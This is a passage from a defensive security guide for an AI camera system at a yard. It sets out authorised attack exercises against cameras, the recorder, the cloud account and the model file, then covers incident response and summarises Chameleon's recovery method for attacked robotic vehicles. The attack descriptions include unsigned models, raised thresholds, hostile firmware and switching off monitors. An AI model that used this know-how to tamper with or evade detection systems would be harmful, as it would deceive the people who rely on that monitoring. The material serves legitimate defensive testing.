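Before any exercise, the yard's manager should give written permission that names the cameras, the hours and the people involved. The cloud provider must agree to any testing that affects its systems. Staff should use a spare camera and test accounts where possible, post a guard wherever the exercise weakens coverage, and choose one person who can stop the exercise at any time. They should save the approved settings beforehand so they can restore them afterwards and check that the restoration worked.

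Each row of the yard's threat table has one exercise. The exercises are designed for a yard that has adopted the defences described earlier, such as signed video and a second approval for new thresholds. The time limits are suggestions and do not come from a standard.

| Where the intruder gets in | Exercise | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Cable from one camera to the recorder | Unplug the camera for a minute; then connect a spare camera that has no valid certificate | An alarm sounds within a minute, and the recorder rejects the spare camera |
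| Elsewhere on the yard's network | Try to open a camera's settings from an ordinary office laptop; then darken the picture with an authorised login | The laptop can't connect, and the dark picture causes an alarm within five minutes |
| Firmware of one camera | Offer a spare camera a harmless update with an invalid signature, then a genuine but outdated one | The camera refuses both, and the refusals appear in a log outside the camera |
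| Camera maker's update path | Hold a tabletop exercise in which the maker announces that its latest update was malicious | Staff list every affected camera within an hour and have a trusted version ready |
| Recorder | Hold back the clips from ten staged walks | Another machine reports the missing uploads within ten minutes |
| Connection from recorder to cloud | Direct the recorder to a test server with an untrusted certificate | The recorder refuses to upload, keeps the clips and warns staff |
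| Cloud account | Ask one supervisor to raise the threshold for a test camera | The change waits for a second approval, and both supervisors get a message within a minute |
| Cloud model file | Ask the provider to put an unsigned copy of the model in a test system | The server refuses to load it, and the yard receives a report |

For each exercise, staff should record when it began, when the first trace appeared, which device recorded it, who noticed and how long it took to restore normal service. They should also record the firmware, model and settings versions, because an update can undo a defence that worked before. If a device logged a trace but nobody read the entry, they should count that as a failure. The guards on duty shouldn't know the exact time of the exercise, or it will measure only how well they perform when they expect an attack.

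In another useful exercise, staff pause detection on the gate camera for ten seconds while a mock intruder walks through the gate. The system passes if the missing messages or the gate switch brings a guard.

A single pass is weak evidence. If a defence works in ten out of ten trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. After 30 passes in 30 trials, that upper limit falls to about 10%. Staff can easily repeat the threshold exercise 30 times but will rarely manage 30 tabletop exercises, so they should treat tabletop results with more caution. After every major update, they should repeat the exercises it affects.

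### Responding to a suspected attack

#### Falling back

When staff suspect a camera, they should stop relying on its detections, even if they do not yet know what went wrong. At the gate, they should post a guard and use the gate switch and any neighbouring camera. The system must treat missing detections as a warning, not as evidence that the yard is empty.

How quickly staff react should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. The recorder can switch to a spare detector automatically, since this does little harm if nothing is wrong. But disconnecting all 200 cameras whenever a detector that raises 2.5 false alarms a day goes off would help the thief.

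#### Keeping the evidence

Staff shouldn't restart a suspect camera, because that may erase evidence. Many network cameras get their power through the network cable, so unplugging the cable may erase evidence too. It is better to block the camera's traffic at the network switch and leave the power on until a specialist has examined the camera.

Meanwhile, staff should copy the original video with its signatures, the logs from the recorder and the cloud service, the network records and the current settings. They should hash each copy, store the hashes elsewhere, and write down how far each device's clock is from the correct time. If the intruder may have been in a fence cabinet, staff should also photograph the cables and keep the photographs in the same file.

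#### Restoring from something the intruder couldn't reach

Some systems can't stop while staff investigate. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes a way for drones and other robotic vehicles to continue after an attack on their control software. It divides the software into 12 to 26 compartments and trains a small neural network to imitate each one. When a monitor detects an attack on a compartment, that compartment's network takes over. The network receives only a fixed list of numbers, so the input that exploited the original program probably won't work on it.

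In five simulated missions under attack, the vehicles finished an average of 7.8 metres from their destinations, all within the 10-metre limit for success. A simpler method that replaced the compartment's output with stored default values missed by an average of 48.2 metres and failed every time. False alarms did little harm, as the average error was 5.4 metres in ten missions where Chameleon replaced a compartment without an attack.

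Chameleon has not been shown to work on a surveillance camera. For the yard, its assumptions matter more than its success rate. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the hardware, the privileged software (including firmware) and Chameleon's own parts are trustworthy, and that the attacker has neither physical access nor full control. The replacement networks are stored on the vehicle, so an intruder who installed hostile firmware could alter them or switch off the monitor. Recovery also never starts if the monitor fails to detect an attack.

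The yard's recovery therefore has to begin outside the suspect device. Staff should keep signed copies of the firmware, models and settings on storage that is normally disconnected, and install them from a clean computer. For a camera, recovery must start with secure boot. If the camera doesn't have it, or staff can't tell whether the hostile software survived, replacing the camera is safer than trusting its reset menu.

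Staff should block stolen cloud logins immediately, using a computer the intruder hasn't used. They should wait until the camera has clean software before setting new camera passwords and keys, because hostile firmware could read them as they are entered. Before the camera returns to service, it should pass an attestation check and tests using the known clips and a night walk.

#### Rechecking past decisions

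Restoring the system doesn't correct the answers it gave while the intruder was there. Staff should find the last time they can show that the camera, model and settings were sound, then run a trusted model on all the video recorded since then. Starting from the date someone noticed the attack is usually too late.

This can take a lot of computing. Thirty days of video from one camera contains about 39 million frames, which would take 36 hours on a machine that analyses 300 frames a second. All 200 cameras would take 300 days. Staff can cut this to under a week by checking only one frame a second from the eight hours of each night, and they can start with the cameras at the gate. A thief who was in view for ten seconds would still appear in about ten of those frames.

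If the stored video may be false too, staff need records from outside the chain, such as the gate switch's log, delivery papers and a count of the containers. They should also exclude feedback from the affected period when retraining the model.

A hospital may recheck stored scans by comparing them with copies on another system or by scanning patients again. Patients whose altered scans looked healthy may need attention most urgently, because erasing a cancer from a scan can leave a sick patient without treatment, while adding a fake one usually leads to more tests.
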